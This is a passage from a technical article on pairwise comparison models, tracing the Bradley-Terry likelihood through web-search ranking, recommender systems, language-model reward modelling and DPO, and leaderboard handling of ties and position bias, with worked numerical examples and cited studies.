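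### The same loss in web search

Microsoft trained a search engine on the logistic pair loss several years before BPR. In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (2005), Burges, Shaked and colleagues introduced RankNet, a neural network that takes 569 features of a query and a web page and returns a score. The logistic function converts the difference between two pages' scores into the probability that the first should rank higher. RankNet compares pages only with others found for the same query, so the query plays the same role as the user in BPR.

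For each of 17,004 queries, people had graded some of the pages from 1 (a poor match) to 5 (an excellent one). In these contests, a page with a higher grade beat a page with a lower one. Burges and colleagues trained on about 3.5 million pairs and scored the first 15 results with NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives the most weight to the top results. RankNet reached 0.488 with two layers and 0.477 with one, against 0.460 for the best of the earlier methods they tried. Burges and colleagues also found the Bradley-Terry model's assumption of underlying worths too restrictive because, as with the unbeaten player, no finite worths can represent a ranking that is certain.

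RankNet's loss counts every pair equally, so training gave as much weight to raising a good page from place 900 as to correcting the first screen of results. In Microsoft's retrospective *RankNet*, Burges describes the remedy, LambdaRank, which multiplies each pair's correction by the amount NDCG would change if the two pages swapped places. A version built on decision trees won a 2010 Yahoo! contest with 1,055 registered teams. These methods no longer maximize the Bradley-Terry likelihood, but they keep the model's scores.

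### BPR against newer recommenders

BPR remains a standard point of comparison. In *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, Said and Bellogín (2026) examined 50 papers from the reproducibility track of the field's main conference and found BPR among the six most used algorithms. According to *On the Impact of Graph Neural Networks in Recommender Systems* (2025), many recommenders that represent users and items as a network also train on the BPR loss, often with extra terms.

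Papers proposing new methods usually report beating BPR, but the comparison is often unfair. *Revisiting BPR* (Milogradskii, Lashinin and colleagues, 2024) found that widely used software versions left out parts of the method and lost up to half its performance. On MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, the versions in two popular libraries did worse than simply recommending the most popular films. With a complete version and careful tuning, BPR came close to two strong rivals, the linear model EASE and the neural network Mult-VAE, and sometimes beat them. The table gives NDCG over the first 100 places.

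| Test | BPR | EASE | Mult-VAE | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, split by user | 0.4012 | 0.4215 | 0.4158 | 0.1906 |
| Million Song Dataset, split by user | 0.3289 | 0.3907 | 0.2973 | 0.0582 |
| MovieLens, split by date | 0.1730 | 0.1698 | 0.1722 | 0.0990 |
| Yelp, split by date | 0.0608 | 0.0527 | 0.0468 | 0.0105 |

The differences between the first three methods in the third row are small enough to be due to chance. The tests split by date are more realistic because they use the past to predict the future, and BPR did best in them.

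Training depends heavily on how the algorithm picks the losers. The model usually already ranks a random untaken item far below the taken one, so 1 − p is near zero and the step barely changes the model. More often drawing untaken items that the model currently scores highly raised BPR's result on MovieLens from 0.388 to 0.401 and cut training from 350 passes to 85.

The main alternative to BPR is the softmax loss, which compares the taken item with many others at once. It uses Luce's choice rule, with exp(x(u, i)) as the worth of item i. *Correct and Weight* (2026) describes softmax as state of the art and BPR as conventional. The measured gap between them varies by dataset. In *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence* (2025), a softmax loss computed on sampled items beat BPR by 0.238 to 0.212 on MovieLens and by 0.055 to 0.052 on data from the games shop Steam,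 but both scored 0.015 on electronics purchases.

### Invented losses

All these methods share a weakness because their data don't distinguish items the user saw and rejected from items the user never came across. Rendle and colleagues acknowledged this. In *Neural Collaborative Ranking*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2018) defend pairs on the ground that they don't label the untaken item as bad, only as less preferred than the taken one. This weaker claim can still be false. Someone who watched a passable film might have preferred one they were never shown, but BPR treats the film they weren't shown as having lost to the one they watched.

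Such losses do harm mainly because they fall unevenly, since services show popular items far more often than others. Suppose a service with 10,000 users shows film P to 90% of them and film N to 10%. P would please 30% of all users and N would please 60%. Assume that being shown each film and liking each film are all independent, and that users watch whatever they are shown and like. Then 2,538 people watch only P and 438 watch only N, so P beats N in 85% of BPR's triples comparing the two. Yet 4,200 people would enjoy only N, and 1,200 would enjoy only P. More data won't correct this, because additional users will produce the same proportions.

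*Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback* (Damak, Khenissi and Nasraoui, 2021) traces the problem to BPR's implicit assumption that users are equally likely to come across every item. The system then makes the problem worse. Once the model ranks P above N, the service shows P to more people, P collects more wins, and the next model trains on a record that the last one helped to produce. *On the User Behavior Leakage from Recommender System Exposure* (2022) also calls this distortion "previous model bias". Even algorithms designed to experiment with their recommendations can suffer from it. *Exposure-Aware Recommendation using Contextual Bandits* (2022) compared three such algorithms and found that they kept showing some items that users often ignored, while rarely showing others that users seldom ignored.

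Sports leagues have nothing quite like this, because they don't record a defeat for a team that didn't play. A weak schedule can still leave a team's strength uncertain.

### Weighting by exposure

One correction gives more weight to choices that the user had little opportunity to make. Let c(u, i) be 1 if user u took item i and 0 otherwise, and let θ(u, i) be the probability that u saw it. Yuta Saito proposed in 2020 to minimize

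Σ [c(u, i)/θ(u, i)] × [1 − c(u, j)/θ(u, j)] × [−ln σ(x(u, i) − x(u, j))]

plus the usual penalty, over all pairs of items, including pairs in which the user took both. The first bracket makes a taken item count ten times if the user had only a 10% chance of seeing it. The second bracket is 1 if the user did not take j, and negative if the user took both items. These negative weights cancel, on average, the losses that BPR invents for items people would have liked.

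In the example, each of the 2,538 people who watched only P now counts as 1/0.9 of a win for P over N, which makes 2,820. Each of the 162 who watched both counts as −10 wins, which takes away 1,620 and leaves 1,200. The same calculation for N gives 4,380 − 180 = 4,200, and both totals equal the true ones.

However, this correction is unstable. A group of 162 people removed more than half of P's wins, and if 20 more of them had watched both films, P's total would have dropped from 1,200 to 1,000. Ren, Tang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Unbiased Pairwise Learning from Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems* that the variance grows with the product of the two items' 1/θ values, so it is worst for the rare items that the correction is meant to help. The total loss can also become negative. In practice, developers limit the large negative values, which makes training stable but brings back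 some of the bias. Ren and colleagues proposed a variant without negative weights, which multiplies 1/θ(u, i) by a second model's estimate of the probability that the user doesn't want the untaken item.

They tested these methods on Yahoo! R3, a dataset whose test ratings cover randomly chosen items, so popularity cannot inflate the results. On a measure of the top five places in the ranking, BPR scored 0.104. Saito's correction scored 0.107 with the limit and 0.104 without it, so the instability had cancelled the entire gain. The new variant scored 0.110, and it beat BPR by about 11% on rarely clicked items. The Chinese internet company Tencent then used the variant to replace a BPR model that had supplied about 30% of the items displayed in its content app. Over seven days, users spent 0.7% more time in the app. Displays of little-seen items rose by 1.3%, and displays of the most shown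 items fell by 2.4%.

A harder problem is that companies rarely know θ. Ren and colleagues estimated it from popularity, as the square root of an item's number of takers divided by that of the most popular item. If P is the most popular film in the example, this gives 1 for P and 0.47 for N, instead of 0.9 and 0.1. These values shrink the error, but P still wrongly beats N, by about 2,356 to 929, because popularity does not reliably show who saw which film. The correction also penalizes items that are popular because they are good. *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2020) raises a further objection. The method assumes that, for given features, seeing an item is independent of liking it, but recommenders are designed to show people items they will probably like.

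A service that logs what it displayed can avoid some of the guesswork by training on items that a user saw and passed over. Rendle describes a common arrangement where one model picks candidates from the whole catalogue and a second model, trained only on displayed items, ranks them. The first model still has to learn from items nobody saw. A service can also show some items at random, as in the video logs that Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) published as *KuaiRand*. Random items give cleaner evidence, but the users who receive them get worse recommendations.

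### From clicks to judged answers

In sport, each competitor has their own strength, and a player who has never played has no rating. Recommenders and RankNet compute strengths from features, so one result also changes the scores of items that were not compared. If the features come from an item's content, such as a film's genre and cast, the model can score a film before anyone has watched it. Similarly, a reward model scores a language model's new answer from the answer's text. Computing scores from features also spreads mistakes. A chess player's lucky win affects a few ratings, but a reward model that has learned to associate winning with an irrelevant feature will overrate every future answer that has it.

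Recommenders also allow two people to have opposite rankings without treating either as an error. An ordinary reward model takes a prompt and an answer but no information about the judge, so it produces one ranking for everyone, like the shared rankings that personalized models outperformed on Netflix. Personalized reward models, which also take information about the judge, are less common. A shared ranking loses more accuracy when judges' tastes differ more, and they may differ much less on answers to a factual question than on films.

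Exposure is less of a problem for human feedback than for clicks, because a judge sees both answers and actually compares them. In Saito's formula, θ is therefore 1 for both answers, so every pair of one chosen and one rejected answer has a weight of 1 and no correction is made. RankNet's graded pages had the same advantage, but Burges and colleagues gave up part of it by adding randomly chosen ungraded pages as examples of low relevance. They did this because some pages graded "poor" were in fact relevant, though some of the added pages may have been relevant too.

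The guarantee covers only the two answers on the screen. A judge may not finish reading a long answer, and an answer's position can affect the choice, as it does with clicks. Whoever collects the feedback also decides which answers judges see. If a language model almost never produces a certain kind of answer, judges will almost never compare it with anything, and the reward model's score for it will be based on their judgments of other kinds.

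## Rating language models and scoring single answers

When a judge picks the better of two answers, developers can count the vote as a win for the language model that wrote it and use such votes to rank models on a leaderboard. They can also count the vote as a win for the answer itself and use it to train a reward model. Both uses rely on the same Bradley-Terry formula, but there is far less evidence about each answer than about each language model.

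Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) compare the two uses in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*. For Chatbot Arena, they cite 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or about 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, each answer usually appears in a single comparison, so N answers have only N/2 comparisons. The table uses some of the datasets that Fang and colleagues list.

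| Dataset | Items | Comparisons | Comparisons per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA basketball | 30 teams | 72,600 | 4,840 |
| Professional men's tennis | 1,800 players | 130,000 | 144 |
| Chess, top players | 8,600 players | 65,000 | 15 |
| Chatbot Arena, public sample | 53 language models | 136,000 | 5,132 |
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers | 320,000 answers | 160,000 | 1 |

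A leaderboard has about as many results per language model as a basketball league has per team, but in the data for a reward model, each answer is usually compared only once.

### Too few comparisons for separate ratings

Rating N items separately takes on the order of N log N comparisons. Even if judges never made mistakes, a sorting method such as quicksort would need about that many to order the items. Fang and colleagues report proofs that this order of magnitude is also enough for a batch fit when the pairs are random. The logarithm appears because random pairing leaves some items out for a long time. Until there are about (N/2) ln N comparisons, at least one item has probably not appeared in any. That is about 320 comparisons for 130 language models. For the 320,000 answers in HH-RLHF, it is about 2 million, more than twelve times the number of comparisons in the dataset.

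More votes would solve only part of the problem, because judges normally compare answers to the same prompt, and no results link one prompt to another. If a thousand people judged every pair, their votes would make the gap within each pair clear, but would give no basis for comparing answers to different prompts or for rating an answer that nobody had judged. Developers train reward models to rate such new answers.

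### Strengths computed from features

Sports analysts have a similar problem when a new team enters a league. In 1973 Springall proposed computing a team's strength as a weighted sum of measured features. In a plain-language account of their work, Sun, Shen and Ton suggest features such as the players' average age and height, their experience of major tournaments and their market value. If x lists the features of one team and z those of the other, then

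P(first team wins) = σ(w₁(x₁ − z₁) + w₂(x₂ − z₂) + …)

where σ is the logistic function and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights. The fit now has to find one weight per feature instead of one strength per team. A thousand matches may be plenty for five weights, even if no team has played more than once, and the same weights give a prediction for a team that hasn't played at all.

BPR does something similar with features it learns from purchases, and reward models learn theirs from text. In the usual design, which Lambert describes in *Reward Modeling*, developers add a small layer to a language model and feed the model the prompt followed by the answer. The model's internal state at the last token (a word or part of a word) is a long list of numbers. The added layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give the score.

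Many sports models estimate a separate strength for each team and add covariates such as home advantage, so a team's rating can rise if it keeps doing better than predicted. A reward model uses only the covariates, so two answers with the same features get the same score, even if judges voted on them very differently.

### One judged pair, step by step

Let r(x, y) be the score for answer y to prompt x. If a judge chose answer c and rejected answer d, the loss for that pair is

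−ln σ(r(x, c) − r(x, d))

This is the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood of the vote with its sign reversed.

Suppose the prompt asks how long to boil an egg. Answer A gives times for a soft and a firm yolk, answer B is a long paragraph about how tastes differ, and the judge chooses A. To keep the arithmetic simple, imagine the network has only two features, specificity and length, with weights of 0.2 and 0.4.

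| Answer | Features | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, chosen | (3, 1) | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| B, rejected | (1, 3) | 1.40 | 1.16 |
| C, answers another prompt, not judged | (4, 1) | 1.20 | 1.56 |

Before training on this pair, the model gives A a probability p of winning of σ(1.00 − 1.40), or 40%, and the loss is 0.91. Training changes each weight by the learning rate, times 1 − p, times A's value for that feature minus B's. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on specificity rises by 0.12 and the weight on length falls by 0.12. A's probability of winning is now 52%, and the loss is 0.65. If A had started three points ahead of B, p would have been 95% and the step less than a tenth as large.

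C's score also rose, although nobody had judged C, because C is specific and specificity now counts for more. A real reward model has thousands of features, and training also changes the layers that compute them. Lambert notes that developers usually go through the data only once, because further passes tend to cause overfitting.

### A free constant for every prompt

A third feature in the example could describe only the prompt, such as whether it is about cooking. A and B answer the same prompt, so they have the same value for this feature and the difference is zero. Training therefore never changes the feature's weight. More generally, replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y) + c(x), where c(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt, doesn't change the difference in r between two answers to that prompt, so the loss stays the same.

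Adding the same constant to every rating in a chess pool or on a language model leaderboard doesn't change the predicted results. With a reward model trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, the constant can differ for each prompt. If the model scores an answer about eggs at 2.1 and an answer about tax law at 1.4, its training data contain no direct evidence that the answer about eggs is better.

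This doesn't matter when a system picks the best of several answers to one prompt. In reinforcement learning, the constant doesn't affect which behaviour is optimal, but it can affect individual updates. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that the constant changes the gradient of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. RLOO, a simpler algorithm, takes each answer's score and subtracts the average score of other answers to the same prompt, which removes the constant.

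The constant matters most when developers use scores to select training data from many prompts at once. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this on 378 prompts, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each of six reward models, they kept the 30% of answers with the highest scores. These had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of 12 other answers to the same prompt. The order within each prompt stayed the same, but the average rating of the top 30% fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33.

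The constants therefore carried useful information, although the pairwise loss doesn't constrain them. The three models trained on pairs lost 0.15 to 0.33 from the subtraction, compared with 0.07 to 0.15 for the three trained on ratings. A likely reason is that prompts share features. A model that has learned from one prompt that specific answers win will also give high scores on other prompts where most answers are specific, as with C in the example. But this is a side effect of training and isn't guaranteed to happen.

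Ratings of single answers can supply the missing evidence. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without a term that matched each prompt's average score to its average human rating. At the larger of two model sizes, the term raised the average rating of the selected answers by 0.12. The model without the term was slightly better at ordering answers to the same prompt, getting 76.1% of pairs right compared with 75.3%. Standard benchmarks measure only this ordering, so they would have given a higher score to the model that selected lower-rated answers.

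### Direct Preference Optimization

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually teach a language model to follow instructions, train a reward model on judged pairs in a separate stage, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as one part of a larger process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Human preferences mainly guide style and other qualities that are hard to specify.

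Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the Bradley-Terry likelihood to the language model itself. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give a short derivation. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the original language model gives answer y to prompt x, and let π(y|x) be the probability after training. RLHF looks for the π that maximizes

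Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y|x) ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

where both sums run over all possible answers. The first sum is the average score. The second, known as the KL divergence, measures how far the model has moved from the original, and β sets the penalty for moving. Now define

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the objective equals β ln Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. That divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best possible model. Solving the definition for the score gives

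r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it involves every possible answer. But β ln Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two scores. The loss for a chosen answer c and a rejected answer d becomes

−ln σ(β ln[π(c|x)/π₀(c|x)] − β ln[π(d|x)/π₀(d|x)])

Developers can minimize this loss directly, without a reward model. An answer's score is now β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before training.

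Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of c and halves that of d. The difference in scores is 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that c wins. For a 90% chance, the probability of c relative to d would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so if c has 200 tokens, making each one 12% more likely is enough, even if the probability of d stays the same.

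DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and its weaknesses, including having no finite optimum when preferences are unanimous. Raheja and Pochhi also note that DPO's scores become unreliable for answers that the original model was very unlikely to give.

### How accurate the scores can become

Proving that a reward model's scores approach the truth requires defining the true scores and explaining why judges depart from them. Sun and colleagues assume that every answer has a fixed true value, and that each judge adds a personal bias to that value and always picks the answer with the higher total. The randomness comes from which judge is selected, whereas in Thurstone's theory it came from one person's changing impressions. If the biases are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, they produce the Bradley-Terry formula, as noisy impressions do under the same conditions. A judge who always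 favours short answers would violate the independence assumption.

Sun and colleagues prove that, with votes of this kind, the error in a network's predicted win probabilities shrinks towards zero as the number of judged pairs grows. They assume that the true value is a smooth function of a fixed set of features, that training comes close to the best possible fit, and that very one-sided pairs are rare. The differences between scores then also approach their true values.

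Rating differences are hard to estimate accurately when one answer nearly always wins, because the logistic curve is flat at its ends. If two answers are evenly matched, an error of one percentage point in the win probability becomes an error of 7 points on the Elo scale. If the better answer wins 99% of the time, the same error becomes about 175 points. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in quality.

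The bound shrinks more slowly as data is added when there are more features. With 2,000 features and a moderately smooth true value, halving the bound could take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much data. The theorem shows that the method is sound with unlimited data, but a developer can't use it to work out how many judgements to collect. Reward models work with far less data, probably because much simpler patterns in the text explain most preferences.

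### The case for using only the order

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate win probabilities, and they propose "order consistency" as the goal instead. They argue this because, when a system writes several answers and shows the user the one with the highest score, any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the choice unchanged. Accurate probabilities do matter to someone betting on a match, who needs to know whether the favourite has a 60% or a 90% chance of winning.

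A theorem guarantees that a model that agrees with nearly all the votes also puts most pairs in their true order, as long as the votes are nearly always right. Even if the model agrees with 99.75% of the votes, and judges are right at least 97.4% of the time on every pair, the theorem guarantees the correct order for only 75% of pairs. Votes from real judges are much noisier, so the practical case for the idea depends on experiments.

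If only the order of the answers matters, developers can also train without pairs. Sun and colleagues label every chosen answer 1 and every rejected answer 0, train a classifier to predict the label from the answer's features, and use the predicted log-odds as the score. Any standard type of classifier will do, such as a set of decision trees. BPR replaced labels with pairs, but the zeros in purchase data included items that customers had never seen, whereas a judge has seen every answer labeled 0. The label still doesn't reflect the strength of the opponent, so an excellent answer that lost to a slightly better one gets the same 0 as a useless answer. But if opponents are chosen at random, better answers to a prompt win more often, and the classifier can still learn the right order.

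Sun and colleagues compared these classifiers with Bradley-Terry reward models in more than 12,000 runs. They used six language models from the Gemma and Llama families, and Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. They used an existing reward model in place of judges and treated its scores as the true scores. To test a newly trained reward model, they generated 500 answers to each test prompt and checked the true score of the answer that the new model scored highest.

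The simulated judges made more mistakes when two answers were close in quality, and the overall share of wrong votes ranged from 5% to 38%. Bradley-Terry did better than the classifiers when fewer than 10% of the votes were wrong. As the share rose, the classifiers lost less accuracy than Bradley-Terry and overtook it. With judge skill held fixed, they also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 votes. In their plain-language account, Sun and colleagues claim only that the classifiers performed about as well as Bradley-Terry in most experiments.

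Bradley-Terry's loss is surprising because the simulated votes followed its formula exactly. Misspecification therefore can't explain the result, and the experiments don't identify another cause. They also don't show whether classifiers would win in normal practice. The reward models tested were all small networks or decision trees working from fixed features, and each experiment took less than ten minutes. Training a standard reward model adjusts a whole language model, and human mistakes may follow patterns that the simulated judges' mistakes didn't.

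### Pairs from different prompts

The likelihood doesn't require both answers to come from the same prompt. A judge could decide whether an answer about eggs helps its reader more than an answer about tax law helps another reader. Sun and colleagues compare this to ranking young footballers in different cities. Local matches rank the players within each city, but only matches between cities show how the cities compare. Similarly, pairs from different prompts provide evidence about the free constants.

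Pairs of answers to different prompts may also be easier to judge. A language model's answers to the same prompt are often similar in quality, while answers to different prompts also differ because some prompts are easier. The longer version of the work, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), calculates the effect for normally distributed scores. If the true scores of answers to one prompt have a variance of 1, a judge of standard skill puts 67.5% of pairs in the right order. If average quality also varies between prompts, with a variance of 3, randomly chosen answers have a total variance of 4, and the judge puts 77.8% of pairs in the right order.

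In the simulations, pairing answers to different prompts gave better reward models than pairing answers to the same prompt, for both datasets, all six language models and all three types of reward model. Sun and colleagues then generated ten answers to each prompt and varied which two they paired. When they paired the two middle-ranked answers, training on pairs from the same prompt often gave little or no improvement, while training on pairs from different prompts helped a great deal. When they paired the best answer with the worst, most of this advantage disappeared. Randomly chosen answers to the same prompt were nearly as similar as the middle-ranked ones, which suggests that ordinary datasets have the same problem.

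These results depend on a simulated judge that can score any answer to any prompt on one scale. A person may not do this consistently, and may vote for the answer to the easier or more interesting question. Pairs from different prompts also don't work with ordinary DPO, because each prompt has its own Z(x), so the two Z(x) terms don't cancel.

### Training on average scores

The argument that only the order of scores matters is strongest when a reward model is used to choose among finished answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that orders every pair correctly is always optimal for this purpose. Reinforcement learning is different because it works with average scores, which depend on how far apart the scores are.

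Suppose a cautious style of answer always scores 1, while a bold style scores 0 half the time and 3 half the time, for a higher average of 1.5. If the top score shrinks from 3 to 1.5, all the scores stay in the same order, but the bold style's average falls to 0.75. Training will now favour the cautious style unless the language model can learn to tell good bold answers from bad ones. The formula for π* also depends on the gaps between scores. With β = 1 and two answers that start out equally likely, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of their combined probability. Doubling all the scores raises this to 88%.

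The distances between scores also affect how fast a language model learns. If all the answers it is likely to give have nearly the same score, training only weakly favours one over another. Razin and colleagues measure this spread with reward variance, the variance of the scores across a model's likely answers to a prompt. They prove a lower limit on training time that doubles when the average variance falls to an eighth of its previous value.

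They tested the idea by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model's scores as the truth. They made one reward model perfectly accurate but hard to learn from by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order. Its reward variance was 0.111, compared with 0.630 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the language model's own answers. All scores were on the same overall scale, so the variances are comparable. The Bradley-Terry model ordered only 66% of pairs of those answers correctly. The language model improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones.

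Across the reward models Razin and colleagues tested, true improvement after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. For the first couple of passes, training with one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training with the true scores, but with longer training the true score stopped rising sooner and sometimes fell. They also found that the best reward model for one language model wasn't always the best for another, so a single ranking of reward models by accuracy can mislead developers.

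### Which guarantees carry over from sport

Most of the statistical theory developed for sport applies to leaderboards. Models win and lose against many others, so Ford's condition holds and every rating is finite. If the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, the ratings approach the true strengths as votes accumulate, and developers can calculate confidence intervals. A model with 26,000 votes, all against evenly matched opponents of known strength, has a standard error of about 2 Elo points. The order of models only a few points apart can still easily change.

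A leaderboard fit matches each language model's number of wins, but a reward model has no comparable guarantee for an individual answer. When a reward model is fully fitted, the total difference between winners and losers in each feature of its last layer, summed over all the judged pairs, equals the total that the model predicts. The model can therefore be right about long answers on average but wrong about any particular long answer.

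A reward model's predictions are also harder to check. On a leaderboard, two language models may be compared hundreds of times, which is enough to check the predicted win rate against the actual one. Developers can hold back some judged pairs and count how many a reward model orders correctly, but each pair usually has only one vote. When the vote and the prediction disagree, developers can't tell whether the score is wrong or most other judges would have voted the other way.

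## Ties, home advantage and the way answers are presented

The plain Bradley-Terry formula does not allow for draws and takes into account only the strengths of the two competitors. Sports statisticians added terms for draws and home advantage, and language model leaderboards now use the same kind of terms.

### Draws as half a win or as a third outcome

The simplest way to handle a draw is to count it as half a win for each side, as Elo's rule does. The formula stays the same, but it can then predict only a player's expected score, so it can't distinguish a pair that draws every game from a pair that splits its games evenly.

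In 1967 P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added a threshold to the theory of noisy impressions. The judge calls a tie if the impressions that A and B make differ by less than the threshold. If A and B have worths a and b, A wins with probability a/(a + νb), B wins with probability b/(νa + b), and otherwise they tie. The parameter ν is at least 1 and increases with the threshold.

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 instead treats the tie as a third option, with a worth of ν√(ab):

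P(A wins) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

In both models, the fit estimates ν along with the strengths, and ties become rarer as the gap between the strengths grows.

Suppose A and B meet 100 times. A wins 45 games, B wins 20, and they draw 35. B then gets the same record against C, with 45 wins, 35 draws and 20 losses. The table shows the lead each method gives A over B and its prediction for a game between A and C.

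| Method | A's lead over B, Elo scale | A's expected score against C | A wins | Draw | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 89 | 73.5% | – | – | – |
| Rao-Kupper | 103 | 73.8% | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Davidson | 141 | 73.4% | 58% | 30% | 12% |

The leads differ because Davidson's model bases its lead on the decided games alone, 45 to 20, while the half-win method compares 62.5 points with 37.5. A one-point lead therefore means something different in each method. The expected scores nearly agree, so the choice hardly matters to someone who only needs a ranking. If every pair meets equally often, the two methods always give the same order, because both set each item's expected score equal to its wins plus half its draws. A bookmaker who takes bets on draws needs a model that predicts them, such as Davidson's.

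### Ties in Chatbot Arena votes

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 versions of these statistical models on 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes covering 129 language models. Ties made up 20.4% of the votes. The original Rao-Kupper and Davidson models predicted ties poorly, with errors above 10%, because they used a single ν for all 3,455 pairs of language models in the data.

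Ameli and colleagues therefore let ν vary from pair to pair. A separate value for each pair would have overfitted the data, so they computed ν from a few numbers, called factors, attached to each language model. The table gives their results for the Rao-Kupper model. Each error is the typical error in the predicted number of ties for a pair, with more weight on pairs that met often. For the last column, they fitted the Rao-Kupper model to 90% of the votes and tested it on the other 10%.

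| Factors per language model | Parameters | Log loss | Error in ties, fitted votes | Error in ties, held-out votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single ν) | 130 | 1.0095 | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| 10 | 1,419 | 1.0055 | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| 20 | 2,709 | 1.0050 | 16.8 | 66.4 |

Using ten factors halved the error on held-out votes, but with twenty the gain disappeared. The log loss hardly changed in either case, because it is calculated from individual votes, which are hard to predict even for someone who knows the exact probabilities. Assigning a probability of one third to each outcome would give a log loss of 1.099.

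Ameli and colleagues also allowed for correlated performance, which Thurstone's full law includes but the simple formula leaves out. Two language models from the same developer may do well and badly on the same prompts. This reduces the noise in the difference between their performances, so a given lead in strength produces more one-sided results. When they added correlations to the half-win version, the error in predicted wins fell from 29.7 to 17.4 on the fitted votes but only from 27.4 to 27.1 on held-out votes, so most of the improvement on the fitted votes probably came from fitting chance patterns.

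The rankings changed little across the 30 versions. Any two versions agreed on the order of at least 98% of language model pairs, and the top places were stable. Correlations changed the order more than the treatment of ties did, mostly lower down the list.

### Two good answers and two bad ones

Football leagues give each team one point for a draw, whether they played well or badly. Sites that collect human feedback often give judges separate buttons for "tie" and "both bad". *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where researchers compare answers to questions about the scientific literature. Of its 20,832 votes, 1,746 were ties and 587 were "both bad".

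Suppose judges compare A and B 100 times, like both answers every time and call a tie. They also compare C and D 100 times and always vote "both bad". If both kinds of vote count as ties, all three methods above rate A equal to B and C equal to D, but provide no basis for comparing A with C. Yet the judges found A's answers acceptable and C's unacceptable, so A would probably beat C if the prompts were similar.

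A "both bad" vote in effect rates each answer on its own. It gives information about absolute quality that ordinary comparisons lack, which could help to fix the free constant a reward model has for every prompt. The vote also depends on the prompt, since two strong models may both fail on a very hard question. A rise in such votes over time could mean harder prompts or stricter judges. Zhao and colleagues used these votes to look for weaknesses that models share. They added cases where one of the top three models lost to a lower-ranked one, and read a sample of 100 from the combined set. Common failures included avoiding the question and misreading the cited papers.

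Both tie models assume that ties indicate similar strength. This is reasonable for chess, but a tie between language models may mostly reflect an easy question. A weak language model and a strong one will both name the capital of France correctly, for example, and the judge will probably call a tie.

### Home advantage

To allow for home advantage, statisticians add a constant h to the difference in strengths. If the home team has strength s and the visitors have strength t, then

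P(home team wins) = σ(s − t + h)

Suppose there are no draws and the home team wins 60% of games between equal teams. Its odds are 1.5 to 1, so h is worth 70 points on the Elo scale. If A is 100 points stronger than B, its effective lead is 170 points at home and 30 away, so it wins 73% of home games and 54% of away games. In chess, White scores about 55%, which makes the first move worth about 35 points.

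When A and B play equally often on each ground, the advantage almost cancels out. A wins 63.5% of the games overall, and a fit without h puts A's lead at 96 points instead of 100. An uneven schedule causes a larger error. If two equal teams always met on one team's ground, a fit without h would rate the hosts 70 points higher. Chess organizers try to give every player White about half the time, and FIDE's rating formula does not adjust for colour.

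### Position in a list of results

The same constant can describe clicks on search results. If each user clicks one of two equally good results, and users choose the upper one twice as often as the lower, the upper position is worth 120 points.

In eye-tracking experiments published in 2005, Thorsten Joachims and colleagues found that students looked at the first two search results about equally often but clicked the first far more often. When the researchers secretly swapped the two results, the top position kept much of its advantage. The students seemed to trust the search engine to put the better result first.

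Position is harder to correct for than home advantage, because search engines put the results they rank as best at the top. It is as if the strongest teams in a league played all their games at home. If a result always appears in first place, a model fitted to its clicks cannot show how many of them are due to its position. In 2006 Filip Radlinski and Joachims proposed correcting for this by swapping neighbouring results at random, so that each result in a pair is on top half the time. Recommender systems that show items in a list have the same problem, in addition to the exposure bias that affects items users never see.

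### Answers on the left and on the right

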